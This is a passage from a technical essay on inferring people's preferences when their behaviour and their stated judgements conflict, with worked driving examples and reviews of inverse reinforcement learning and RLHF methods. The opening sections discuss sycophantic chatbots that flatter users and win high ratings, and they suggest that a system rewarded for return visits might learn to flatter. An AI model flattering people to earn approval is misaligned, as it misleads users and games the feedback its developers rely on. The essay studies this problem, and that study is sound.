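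People in this experiment rated the more sycophantic version as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. This is consistent with the other studies. The flattering chatbot that Cheng and colleagues built endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do, and people rated it above a less flattering one. Naveed and Fain found that ratings fell when the model was less agreeable than usual but didn't rise when it was more agreeable. These results suggest that people like roughly the amount of agreement that current chatbots already provide. Chatbots may provide that amount because developers train them partly on what people like. The withdrawn GPT-4o update is a possible exception, because its test users apparently liked a model that was more flattering than the one before, though the update changed other things too.

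### Two judgements at different moments

On feeds, the conflict is mainly between what people do and what they say, but in chatbots it can be between two judgements. In a survey by Coelho and Hale, cited by Naveed and Fain, people asked in general terms what they want from AI mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. Yet the people who had just talked to the accuracy-first version gave it lower ratings. Different people answered the two questions, so the results don't prove that anyone contradicted themselves, but they are what one would expect if a person judges honesty differently in principle than just after being corrected.

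Suppose a man tells a chatbot about a quarrel with his sister, and it assures him that he was right. He gives the answer a thumbs-up. Three weeks later, he and his sister still aren't speaking, and he wishes the chatbot had told him to call her. Both are his judgements of the same answer, but only the first reaches the developer. A fused learner would find no conflict in his data, because he kept using the chatbot, which agrees with his recorded judgement. Cheng and colleagues collected their ratings straight after the conversations, so their experiments can't show how often people change their minds in this way.

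### The case for trusting clicks

Critics of surveys have a good argument that clicks are better evidence of what people want than survey answers are. Saying you want serious journalism takes no effort and makes you look good, even if only to yourself, while reading it takes twenty minutes. Clicks can also reveal interests that people would never report. A man who worries about his drinking, or a teenager who doubts her family's religion, may read about it every night but never select the topic on a form, so a feed that followed only stated wishes would show them nothing about it.

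The evidence for image management is mixed in the cases above. Customers may have queued worthier films than they felt like watching in order to look good, but their lists were private, and they had to give up one of their three places to a film they might not watch. On Twitter, people asked for fewer tweets from their political opponents, though asking for more could have made them look open-minded. Committed partisans, however, may make a good impression by rejecting the other side.

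*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collected users' posts about ChatGPT, and some posters said that validation from its flattering answers had helped their mental health. Others lost confidence in their work once they realised the praise was automatic. These are self-reports from people who chose to post, so they don't show which reaction is more common, but they are a reason not to treat every high rating of a kind answer as a mistake.

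Even when a person clicks out of real interest, the click doesn't show how much of the subject they want to see. A man who reads an article at midnight about drinking may be grateful for it and still not want the topic at the top of his feed at breakfast.

### Ranking by surveys, return visits and instructions

Milli and colleagues note that platforms rarely observe stated preferences, because few people fill in surveys or press a "do not recommend" button. This leaves little data for a platform that wants to rely less on clicks. They simulated a stated-preference feed by reordering tweets that people had already rated. Nobody scrolled through it, so they couldn't measure whether people would have stayed as long or come back as often.

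Ranking by survey answers doesn't always make a feed more one-sided. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, who defined people's own group by race or religion instead of politics. In that study, ranking by engagement showed people more content from their own group than ranking by stated preference did. One interpretation is that people favour their own race or religion on impulse but would rather not, whereas they favour their own party both on impulse and on reflection. If so, the effect of switching from clicks to surveys depends on which biases people endorse.

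One proposed method uses a few survey answers to interpret many clicks. It counts passive behaviour, such as lingering, only to the extent that it predicts what people say they value. In the Twitter audit, this would presumably have given less weight to whatever made people linger on angry political tweets.

Another method learns from when people return instead of how long they stay. That makes sense in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, where the impulsive self prolongs a visit but the reflective self decides whether to open the app. The method is less reassuring for chatbots, because the people who became less willing to apologise after talking to a flattering AI were also more willing to use it again. A system rewarded for return visits might therefore end up flattering them too.

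Users can also give instructions in advance. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would give people more control over how ChatGPT behaves. Someone who wants frank criticism could then ask for it before she has anything to defend. She might not enjoy it when it comes. But the people who disliked the accuracy-first assistant in Naveed and Fain's studies were randomly assigned to it, and they might have taken correction better from an assistant they had told to correct them.

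## What a conflict shows about the learner's model of the person

The audit of Twitter's feed could reveal a conflict because it measured what the algorithm chose separately from what readers said they wanted. A learner that merges demonstrations and stated preferences into one estimate can produce an estimate that looks sound even when the two contradict each other.

Suppose a driver stays 1.2 seconds behind the car in front in each of ten recordings. She then watches ten pairs of clips, in which one car leaves a gap of 1.6 seconds and the other 2.4, and picks the 2.4-second gap every time. The learner assumes that she has a single ideal gap of θ seconds, and that reward falls with the square of the distance from it:

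r(gap) = −(gap − θ)²

It sets β to 5 for both signals and starts with every θ equally likely. The demonstration formula then says that the gaps she drives at should scatter around θ in a bell curve, with a standard deviation of about 0.32 s. The comparison formula becomes:

P(she picks 2.4 over 1.6) = 1 / [1 + exp(−8 × (θ − 2))]

This is more than one half only if θ is above 2 s, the midpoint of the two gaps. The choices alone therefore imply that θ is above 2 s, and probably above 2.3 s, while the driving alone implies that it is 1.2 s, give or take 0.1 s.

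Multiplying the two together gives an estimate of 1.83 s with a spread of about 0.07 s. The learner is now more certain than it was from the driving alone, and assigns about 95% probability to gaps between 1.70 and 1.97 s. But she never drove at such a gap, and someone who wanted it would have picked the other clip in each pair. Ten times as much data of both kinds would shrink the spread to 0.02 s without changing the estimate.

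### Checking the estimate against the data

The learner can detect the problem by comparing the data its estimate predicts with the data it has, which statisticians call a predictive check. A driver whose ideal gap was 1.83 s would pick the 2.4-second clip about 21% of the time, so the chance of ten such picks in a row is about 1 in 6.5 million. The average of ten drives should usually fall within 0.1 or 0.2 s of θ, but hers is 0.63 s away, or 6.3 standard errors, which would happen by chance less than one time in a billion. The estimate fails even though the check is lenient, since the learner chose the estimate to fit the same data.

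Each signal needs its own check. With 1,000 recordings and only ten choices, the estimate would be 1.21 s, and the average fit over all 1,010 observations would look excellent. But the estimate would give each of her ten choices a probability of about 0.2%.

A failed check means that at least one of the learner's assumptions about her is wrong, but it doesn't show which one. She may not have been free to leave a longer gap. The reward may depend on something besides the gap. She may answer comparison questions by a different rule from the one in the formula, or have a consistent bias when she drives or when she judges. Some methods widen the probability distribution over possible rewards, which reflects the uncertainty better than a single estimate of 1.83 s but doesn't explain the conflict either.

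### Wants and biases

The check would have passed with either signal alone, because an ideal gap of 1.2 s fits the driving perfectly and one of 2.5 s fits the choices almost as well.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone doesn't determine what a person prefers. They describe a person as a pair, a reward and a planner that turns the reward into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skills, biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour, since a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the behaviour observed. Watching the person in more situations doesn't necessarily help, because a planner can fit the behaviour in those as well. So whatever a machine does without knowing the reward, there is some reward it can't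 rule out under which it loses at least half of the most it could lose.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler explanations, as scientists often do with this kind of problem, doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. By this measure, three absurd accounts of the driver are among the simplest. In the first, she wants nothing and happens to drive at 1.2 s. In the second, she is perfectly rational and wants only to do exactly what she does. In the third, she wants to avoid doing exactly that, and always does the opposite of what she wants. A sensible account would have to record how strong each of her biases is in each situation, which takes a longer program. They support this claim about length with informal arguments and call it a conjecture. But they prove that simplicity can't distinguish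 a sensible account from its mirror image, in which both the reward and the planner are reversed.

In one everyday example, Alice has a strong hand at poker, but Bob is betting so confidently that he may hold the one hand that beats hers. She calls his bet. She may want to win money and think the odds favor her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think his confidence means he has the better hand. Her call fits both explanations, even though the rewards they assume are exact opposites.

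The theorem concerns a single stream of behaviour, but picking a clip is also behaviour, so the argument covers a driver who both drives and answers questions. The table compares three explanations of her driving and her answers.

| What the learner assumes | Gap she wants | Predicted average gap when she drives | Chance of all ten picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| She drives and judges by the same ideal | 1.83 s | 1.83 s | 1 in 6.5 million |
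| She drives 1.3 s closer than she wants | 2.5 s | 1.2 s | 83% |
| She judges as if she wanted 1.3 s more than she does | 1.2 s | 1.2 s | 83% |

The second signal rules out the first explanation, which the driving alone could not have done. But the other two explanations fit the evidence equally well, and more data of the same kind will not distinguish between them.

To choose between them, the learner needs a belief about which wishes are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, and the learner can't get it from observation alone. If the learner assumes that people recognise a good gap when they see one, it infers that she wants about 2.5 s and that her driving shows the size of her bias. If it assumes that experienced drivers drive as they want to, it infers that she wants 1.2 s and that the bias is in her judgement.

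One could ask her which of the two was the mistake, but her answer would be a third signal that needs interpreting in the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 experiment in which some people changed their minds about which of two choices was rational after hearing an argument for one of them. They also cite a survey in which the order of the questions changed what people said about their values. But they also argue that people must share some normative assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody else is being irrational, and that a learner might be able to use those assumptions.

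### Gaps she could not have left

The learner may be wrong about which options the person has. Suppose that on the road she drives, another car pulls in whenever she leaves a gap of more than 1.2 s. Even if she wanted 2.4 s, she would drive at about 1.2 s, the longest gap she can keep. Once the learner removes the impossible gaps from its list of options, the conflict disappears and its estimate of her preferred gap rises above 2 s, though the data then set no upper limit on it.

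*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies what happens when a learner is wrong about the set of options a person chose from. In one example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright wrapping makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger packet will infer that she likes bright wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

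They then ran simulations in which a robot learned from a demonstration of crossing a grid with patches of lava. The simulated person picked the best route from her own set of routes, and the robot interpreted her choice using a different set. In half or more of the cases, this mismatch didn't worsen the robot's behaviour. It did the most damage when the person's set lacked the best route and each set contained routes missing from the other. In the extreme case, the robot takes the person's choice for the worst one available and becomes confident that she wants the opposite of what she does.

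In one simulation, a small and natural misunderstanding led the robot to learn a badly wrong reward. The person considered only routes that ended at the goal, since that is what "goal" means to most people. The only route that avoided the lava altogether ended somewhere else, and the robot assumed that she had considered it and rejected it.

Freedman and colleagues also proved that assuming the wrong set of options does no harm on average if the person would make the same choice from either set and the robot is as likely to overestimate her options as to underestimate them. The second condition rarely holds in practice, because the usual learner assumes that people can do anything the robot can, so it always errs in the same direction.

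Comparisons are safer in this respect because both options are on the screen. But a viewer can still miss the difference between two clips, as the shopper missed the cheaper peanuts.

### A feature missing from the reward

The reward may also leave something out. In the driving studies, it most likely left out who is in control. If the learner allows separate ideal gaps, 1.2 s for driving and 2.5 s for riding as a passenger, they account for everything the driver did.

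This repair is a little too easy. A learner could remove any conflict by adding a feature that records whether the person is acting or judging, so the feature needs independent evidence. For example, the researchers could ask the driver to compare clips as if she were at the wheel. If control explains the conflict, she should now prefer the shorter gap.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a way for a robot to detect that its model may be missing features. The robot estimates β along with the reward instead of fixing it in advance. If a reward explains what the person did, β is high for that reward. If β is low for every reward the robot can represent, the person probably cares about something those rewards leave out, and the robot can stop and ask.

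In a test of the idea, twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup to a table. The robot could represent only three concerns: moving efficiently, keeping the cup near the table and keeping it away from a laptop. When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave a high β for the right reward. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot could not represent, β was low for every reward.

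In another study, twelve more people corrected the arm while it moved. Ignoring corrections that the robot couldn't explain led to clearly fewer errors when it lacked the relevant feature, and did no measurable harm when it had the feature. Participants also noticed that the robot made fewer changes they hadn't intended. In all these tests, the researchers had told people what to care about, so the researchers knew when the robot's list of features was incomplete.

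The warning does not always appear. When the participants started from a different position, some who were protecting their clothes also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. The more kinds of reward a robot can represent, the more likely one of them is to fit the person's behavior by accident.

The driver would trigger the warning only because she gave two signals. β would rise without limit if it were fitted to either signal alone, since she is perfectly consistent within each. Fitting both together lowers β from the assumed 5 to about 0.9 and moves the estimate of θ to 1.69 s. This is still not a good explanation, because it gives the ten picks a probability of 1 in 13,000.

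A low β could also mean that she was careless, but the details of the data can distinguish carelessness from a flawed model. With β at 0.9, the model predicts that her gaps will scatter by about 0.74 s and that her choices will be mixed, with 2.4 s winning about 39% of the time. Her actual gaps and choices don't vary at all. A low β also doesn't show what is wrong with the model. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a person who doesn't follow the noisy-rational formula. Giving each signal its own β, however, changes how much weight each one gets.

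*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a method for finding features that demonstrations leave poorly specified. It starts from the observation that people keep a feature much the same in every demonstration if they care about it and can control it. If a feature varies widely, the robot says in plain language that it is unsure about that feature and asks for demonstrations that address it. The robot recovered the reward significantly better with these targeted requests than with random ones. The method suits people who neglect a feature because they are busy with something else or find it physically hard to control. But the driver's gap is 1.2 s every time, so the method would treat it as well specified and the robot would have no reason to ask about it.

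### What a comparison measures

The learner may instead be misreading the comparisons. The usual formula assumes that people prefer the clip with the larger total reward, counting only what happens within the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) that people judge by regret, or how far the behaviour in the clip falls short of the best possible.

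Consider a walker who has to reach a door and loses one point for each step. Two clips both start five steps from the door and last two steps. In one he walks towards the door, and in the other he walks away from it. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual formula predicts that people will choose between them at random. Where chance plays no part, regret also takes account of where the clip ends:

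regret = best possible total from the start − (reward in the clip + best possible total from the end)

| Clip | Best total from the start | Reward in the clip | Best total from the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the door | −5 | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| Away from the door | −5 | −2 | −7 | 4 |

With β at 1, the regret model predicts that people will prefer the first clip 98% of the time. A learner that assumes people add up rewards can fit that preference only by assigning a higher reward to the steps towards the door themselves.

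Knox and colleagues collected comparisons from crowd workers, who watched an agent make deliveries on a grid. The regret model predicted the workers' answers better than the usual model did, and the rewards it learned led to behaviour that suited people better. Knox and colleagues also proved that unlimited regret-based comparisons identify a reward with the right optimal behaviour, whereas comparisons based on total reward may not. For example, suppose someone can choose between a certain 0 points and a gamble with an even chance of losing 10 points or winning a prize. If they compare only outcomes and never make a mistake, they rank winning above 0 and 0 above losing whether the prize is 9 points or 11, even though the gamble is the better choice only when the prize is 11.

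A clip that ends just before a queue of brake lights could produce this kind of conflict for the driver. She might reject the 1.6-second gap because of what is about to happen, even though she is content with 1.2 seconds on an open road. The learner would treat her answer as evidence of a general preference for long gaps.

The regret model assumes that people can tell good decisions from bad ones, which is less true when they know little about the task. Knox and colleagues also suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and on how the question is asked. The contractors in the Atari study, for example, were told to judge only the outcome they could see. Showing whole episodes that start from the same place can reduce the ambiguity. If chance plays no part in those episodes, the two models make identical predictions.

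### How much damage a small error can do

No model of a person will ever be exactly right, so it matters whether a learner using a nearly correct model will infer a nearly correct reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging result and one encouraging result about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

The learner's model can be arbitrarily close to a person's real behaviour and still lead to a reward that is badly wrong. Suppose that drivers who want a three-second gap sometimes, out of an odd habit, leave a gap of exactly 1.200 s. If the range of affected gaps is narrow enough, the habit hardly changes their behaviour overall. But a recording of exactly 1.200 s would be strong evidence for a three-second ideal, and a learner that doesn't know about the habit would infer an ideal of 1.2 s. The proof needs a bias at precisely the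 actions that appear in the data, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

The encouraging result rules out such spikes by requiring the probability of each action to change smoothly as the reward changes. A number c measures how sharply the probability curves downwards as the reward moves away from the one that best fits the action. On average over possible data sets, the error then has a limit:

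squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence between real and assumed behaviour

The divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. In the driving example, c is 10. If she drives 0.1 s closer than she wants, the divergence is 0.05, and the formula limits the error in θ to 0.1 s. If she drives 1.2 s closer, the divergence is 7.2 and the limit is 1.2 s. In both cases, a learner that uses only the driving makes an error equal to the limit. So the theorem guarantees a small error only when the bias is small.

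Hong and colleagues also tested the idea with ten people playing a game that involved landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate all ten together, then changed the learner's model of the human step by step from a near-perfect pilot to something closer to this imitation. As the model got closer, the learner inferred the pad's position more accurately. In real use, nobody would have an accurate imitation of the person's mistakes, matched to a known goal, to move the model towards.

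Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which departures from each of the standard human models leave the inferred reward correct. Their conditions apply to any algorithm built on those models. They also point out that the purpose of the reward matters. If engineers want a car that drives as the driver does, a 1.2 s gap is a useful answer even if she wishes she kept further back. It is an error only if they treat it as the gap she wants.

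Both analyses concern demonstrations, so neither one limits the error of a learner that multiplies demonstrations and comparisons together.

### Building the bias into the model

If researchers know what kind of bias to expect, they can include it in the human model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for people who give too much weight to immediate rewards, and infers the size of the bias together with the preferences. With such a model, researchers could use the conflict between the film-rental customers' lists and their viewing to estimate how strong their present bias is.

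In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming that a biased person was noisily rational did far more harm than the bias itself. In one example, a walker who can see only a few steps ahead goes to the nearer of two rewards because he hasn't noticed the other. A learner that assumes he considered both concludes that the nearer reward can't be much worse. Knowing about his limited view lets the learner avoid this mistake. According to Hong and colleagues, the same work found that the reward can be easier to infer from behaviour with a known bias than from perfect behaviour.

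Researchers rarely know the bias in advance, so Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn it from data in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). They trained a neural network to imitate how a person plans. This could work better than making a wrong assumption about the person, but the network planned less accurately than an exact method, and that loss was much larger than the gain. They concluded that learners will need some prior knowledge of human biases for the foreseeable future.

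A newer approach allows the bias to change over time. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a person who starts out unskilled and improves with practice. They prove that some methods can infer her reward with guaranteed accuracy under certain assumptions about how she improves, and that no such guarantee is possible in other cases. This could help with a beginner on a robot arm, but it would help less with the driver, because the driver's gap stays the same across all the recordings.

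All of these methods assume that the bias is in the person's behaviour. Applied to the driver, they would infer that she drives too close and really wants about 2.5 s, but only because they cannot represent a biased judgement. To treat the two signals evenly, the learner would need a model of how each can go wrong, and the two explanations would then fit equally well again.

### When the signals agree

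Suppose the driver had picked the 1.6-second gap all ten times. The estimate would be 1.2 s with a spread of 0.1, it would give her ten picks a combined probability of 98%, and every check would pass. But she may underestimate how far a car travels before it stops, and would want 2.4 s if she knew. That mistake would affect both her driving and her choices, so the learner would be wrong by 1.2 s despite passing the checks. In the earlier case, where the signals conflicted, its error would have been only about half as large.

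Multiplying the signals makes this worse because it treats them as independent evidence, which counts the same misconception twice. The players who misjudged gravity while flying the spacecraft might well have misjudged it while comparing clips, though Hong and colleagues didn't ask them to compare any. The same double counting can happen when developers train a language model on demonstrations from a chatbot that was already trained on annotators' preferences.

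Agreement between what people demonstrate and what they say they prefer is better evidence when the two would probably go wrong in different ways. A person who steers a robot arm badly can still see whether a cup is level, so if her steering and her choices both favour a level cup, clumsiness probably isn't the explanation. Researchers could explain stopping distances to the driver and have her repeat both tasks. If she then kept further back and picked the longer gap, her earlier driving and choices had agreed because the same mistake affected both. If nothing changed, the researchers could rule out that misconception, but not one they hadn't thought to correct.

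## Trusting one signal more, or using the two in order

Engineers often have to build a system before they know why a person's behaviour and judgements conflict. They commonly give one signal more weight, which they can do by assigning each signal its own β.

The driver in the example stays 1.2 s behind the car in front but always picks a 2.4-second gap over a 1.6-second one. With β at 5 for both signals, the estimate of her ideal gap peaked at 1.83 s. Lowering β to 0.5 for her driving, while keeping it at 5 for her choices, moves the peak to 2.24 s. In the learner's model, her gaps now scatter around her ideal by about 1 s instead of 0.32 s, so ten drives at 1.2 s count for much less against ten clear choices.

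In this example, the driving's influence on the estimate depends on β multiplied by the number of recordings. Cutting β to a tenth therefore has the same effect as deleting nine of the ten recordings, and that effect shrinks as more recordings arrive. With a hundred drives at β = 0.5 and the same ten choices, the estimate is back at 1.83 s. Giving the driving more weight as recordings accumulate would be sensible if her errors were random, because they would average out. But she leaves 1.2 s every time, and a lower β treats this steady bias as noise.

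### Measuring β with a known reward

Engineers usually set β by hand or leave it at 1. Ghosal and colleagues estimate it from tasks where the reward is already known. They show a person a grid of coloured tiles and the reward for each colour, then ask her to steer across the grid or say which of two routes is better. Because they know the reward, they can find the β that makes her steps or answers most probable. They fit a separate β for each kind of feedback, then use those values to infer unknown rewards.

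In their simulations, the learner fitted β from four known rewards, with five pieces of feedback on each. It then inferred a new reward about as well as a learner given the true β. A learner that assumed β was 1 did clearly worse when the simulated people were much noisier than that value implies.

Overestimating β does more damage than underestimating it. Suppose a person's demonstration is worth one unit of reward less than the best one available to her. The noisy-rational formula gives that demonstration a probability of at most exp(−β) under her true reward. That bound is 37% when β is 1, 0.7% when β is 5 and 0.005% when β is 10. A learner that sets β too high can therefore assign almost no probability to her true reward after one poor demonstration.

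Ghosal and colleagues also offer a proof that underestimating β is harmless when people choose perfectly, but it leaves out the formula's denominator. Its conclusion, that the true reward fits such choices at least as well as any other reward whatever β the learner assumes, is therefore too strong. If the driver wants a gap of 2.5 s, picking 2.4 s over 1.6 s is a perfect choice, but an ideal of 4 s would make that pick even more probable. Still, when someone picks the better of two clips, her true reward gives the pick a probability of at least one half at any β, so a low β can slow the learner down but can't make it reject her true reward. The simulations also showed that underestimates did much less harm than overestimates, and Ghosal and colleagues advise engineers to err on the low side.

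That advice is about how confident to be, and it doesn't help much in choosing between two conflicting signals. If the learner lowers β to 0.5 for both the driving and the choices, the estimate moves to 1.66 s with a spread of about 0.3 s. The new estimate is more cautious, but it is also further from what she chose.

Underestimating β also causes problems when the learner chooses which kind of feedback to request. In one simulation, people were very good at comparing and very bad at demonstrating. A learner that assumed β was 1 for both kinds of feedback underestimated how reliable the comparisons were, so it made poor use of the option to request them.

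### Biased people and slippery controls

In the simulations, fitting β improved the inferred reward for people who gave too little weight to later rewards and for people who attended mainly to the most intense moments. For people with both biases, the loss fell from 0.37 to 0.11, on a scale where 0 is as good as knowing the true reward and 1 is no better than acting at random. A learner with an exact model of the biases had a loss of 0.05.

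Fitting β did not help with optimists, who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. The best β for a short-sighted person was about the same whatever reward she pursued, so a value measured on one reward worked for another. The best β for an optimist varied more, and when the optimism was extreme, no combination of reward and β described the behaviour well. Fitting β also failed for severely short-sighted people, even though their best β was stable, because many different rewards explained their behaviour about equally well.

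Ghosal and colleagues then tested the method on seven people. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards shown on the screen. The researchers deliberately made demonstrating hard. The grid moved at six steps a second, and a player who pressed no key kept sliding in the same direction. For comparisons, people could study both routes for as long as they liked and see a count of the tiles of each colour.

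The researchers fitted each person's β on four of the rewards and used it to infer the fifth. With demonstrations, this worked better than assuming β was 1 (p = .02), and it worked better still when the learner could choose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = .0001). Fitting β made no significant difference with comparisons alone, which people answered almost perfectly. The p-values may be too small, since the 35 trials came from only seven people. Each person gave both signals but was always pursuing a reward the researchers had assigned, so the study could detect clumsiness but not a conflict between what people do and what they want.

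The method has the same limit with the driver. If researchers asked her to keep a 2.5-second gap, she could probably do it. They would conclude that β is high for her driving, and the learner would trust her usual 1.2-second gap as much as before. Pursuing a known reward shows how well she can follow an instruction, but not why she drives closer without one.

Suppose instead that she misjudges distance and leaves 1.2 s when asked for 2.5. Fitting β to those errors gives about 0.3, and the estimate based on her ten drives and ten choices becomes 2.30 s. But the test also showed that she falls 1.3 s short every time, so a learner could add 1.3 s to her usual gap and get 2.5 s. β reflects the size of her errors but not their direction, which is more useful when the bias is steady.

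### Why DemPref asks for demonstrations first

Another strategy is to use the signals in sequence. The order matters when early data affect which questions come next. If all the data have already been collected, the order makes no difference, because the learner multiplies the same probabilities either way. For example, the driver's ten recordings and ten choices give 1.83 s in any order.

DemPref, the robot-arm method that starts from a rough guess, collects demonstrations before comparisons. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this order yields at least as much information about the reward as the reverse. A demonstration is equally informative whenever it arrives, because the robot has no influence over what the person shows. But the robot chooses the comparisons, so it can use them to ask about whatever the demonstrations left unclear.

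The theorem assumes that the person will give the same demonstrations in either case, that the learner's formulas correctly describe how she demonstrates and answers, and that the robot always asks the most informative question it can find. The argument is sound for a single question, but picking the best next question each time need not produce the best series, and Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee it will.

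They checked the result in four simulated tasks with one demonstration and 15 questions. Putting the demonstration first was consistently better, but only slightly. They used a single demonstration because the order hardly mattered with more. The demonstration was also the best of 500,000 candidate motions, so the test doesn't show what happens when learning starts from a poor one.

Ghosal and colleagues object to a general rule of starting with demonstrations. A learner that can request either kind of feedback should request whichever is more informative, which depends on β. When β is high, a demonstration is more informative because the person has chosen it from everything she could have done. When β is low, her demonstration may well reveal little about her reward, whereas a comparison can restrict her to two options the learner picked for being informative. Ghosal and colleagues found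 that comparisons were more informative at low β even when people were equally reliable at both tasks.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about when to use demonstrations that the robot will get anyway. Ghosal and colleagues ask whether the robot should request demonstrations at all, which is probably the more useful question when the person struggles with a joystick.

A steady bias creates another problem, which neither analysis covers. After ten demonstrations in which the driver keeps a 1.2-second gap, with β at 5, the learner would assign a probability of about 99.8% to her preferring 1.6 s to 2.4 s. A method that selects questions with uncertain answers would therefore not ask her to choose between those two gaps, although her answer would expose the conflict. It would ask about gaps near 1.2 s instead. If it offered her 0.8 s and 1.6 s, her choice of 1.6 s would raise the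 estimate by only about 0.03 s. DemPref reduces this risk by setting β very low for demonstrations, so that the learner remains quite uncertain after them. Engineers could also include a few questions whose answers the learner already predicts with high confidence.

### The penalty for drifting from the imitator

Language-model developers use the signals in order too, first training an imitator on example answers and then adjusting it with comparisons. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (2024) describes this procedure, including a penalty that most versions apply in the last step:

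training objective = average reward − λ × drift

The drift is the divergence between the model's answers and the imitator's, and λ sets how much it costs. Nobody can compute the drift exactly, because a language model has far too many possible outputs, so developers approximate it during reinforcement learning. If training could find the best possible model, the result would be:

P(answer) ∝ P(imitator gives the answer) × exp(reward / λ)

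The demonstrations still influence the final model after imitation training ends, because the imitator's probability multiplies everything else. Suppose the people who write the examples give a curt answer nine times out of ten and a careful one otherwise, while the people who compare answers prefer the careful one nine times out of ten. With β at 1, the Bradley-Terry formula turns that preference into a reward gap of about 2.2. The table shows how often the final model gives the careful answer.

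| λ | Careful answers |
|---|---|
| 10 | 12% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 90% |
| 0.1 | Over 99.9% |

Collecting more comparisons wouldn't change these figures, as long as people kept preferring the careful answer at the same rate. The reward model's estimate of the gap, 2.2, would become more precise, but the penalty would keep the final model just as close to the imitator. In DemPref, by contrast, enough comparisons will outweigh a fixed number of demonstrations.

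The penalty most suppresses good answers that the demonstrators almost never gave. If the imitator has a one-in-a-million chance of producing an excellent answer and λ is 1, that answer needs a reward about 13.8 units above the alternatives for the model to give it half the time.

Developers have a good reason to accept this, because staying close to the imitator limits the damage that heavy training against a reward model can do, as happened with the Reddit summaries. But λ also determines how much the demonstrations count when they conflict with the comparisons. A developer who raises λ because the reward model is unreliable also gives more weight to the writers' curtness, whether or not anyone wanted it.

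### Training on both signals together

The language-model pipeline can also be seen as adding two rewards. *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (2024) shows that, in a simple model of choice, imitation learns a reward implicitly. The best imitator gives each answer as often as it occurs in the examples, as a noisily rational chooser would under some reward. If curt answers are nine times as common as careful ones, the implied reward for curt answers is 2.2 higher. The comparisons imply an equal gap in favour of careful answers, so with λ at 1 the two cancel, which explains the even split in the table.

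The paper's alternative trains a single reward on both demonstrations and comparisons, while training the model to score well under that reward. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a review of such methods, calls this Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback, or AIHF. Setting one parameter to zero separates reward learning from policy learning and recovers the usual two-step procedure.

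According to the review, learning the reward from varied data makes the model more robust, for instance when there are many more demonstrations than comparisons or the reverse. This makes sense if both kinds of data reflect the same reward. A reward model trained on only a handful of comparisons is unreliable, and adding a large set of demonstrations can make it more reliable.

If the signals conflict, the shared reward ends up closer to the signal with more data, as with the dirty pans. In the curt-or-careful case, the two-step procedure instead gives an even split when λ is 1, regardless of how much data there is of each kind. Engineers who train on both signals together can weight the data to compensate, but they then have to decide how much each signal should count, much as they do when choosing λ or β.

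Joint training may still make better use of demonstrations than plain imitation. Both *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* and the review favour learning a reward from the example answers instead of only copying them, and according to the review, the resulting model should generalize better. That could help with requests unlike any in the examples. But a reward inferred from curt examples will still favour curt answers, and a model that generalizes well would give curt answers to new requests too.

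### Six kinds of feedback from one reward

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* combined six kinds of simulated feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, scores for groups of similar situations and actions, and comparisons between such groups. The researchers trained a separate reward model on each kind, using 10,000 pieces of feedback at a time, in ten simulated tasks that included running, swimming and merging into traffic.

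The scores for groups of situations, rather than comparisons, usually worked best, though they would be hard to collect from people. In the swimming task, demonstrations worked best. Rewards learned from demonstrations often bore little resemblance to the true reward, yet an agent using them could still perform nearly as well as the experts. A learned reward can evidently give things the wrong value and still favour the right behaviour.

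The researchers averaged the predictions of all six reward models. They also tried weighting each model by its certainty, measured by how closely the predictions of slightly different copies agreed. In a running task with a two-legged cheetah, the combination matched the best single type of feedback. In a walking task, it did no better than the average single type, and sometimes worse. In preliminary experiments with the cheetah, leaving out the corrections, which had performed worst, improved the combination. Adding more signals therefore doesn't guarantee a better reward, even when no one is biased.

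All six kinds of feedback came from one true reward. The researchers computed the ratings and comparisons directly from it, and the demonstrations came from agents trained to maximise it. They also tested each type with random errors added, so the study shows how well these methods handle noise, but it contains no systematic conflict between what a person does and what she judges best. The researchers list a related mismatch among their limitations, which is that the expert agents were imperfect and their demonstrations might not maximise the reward that determined the ratings.

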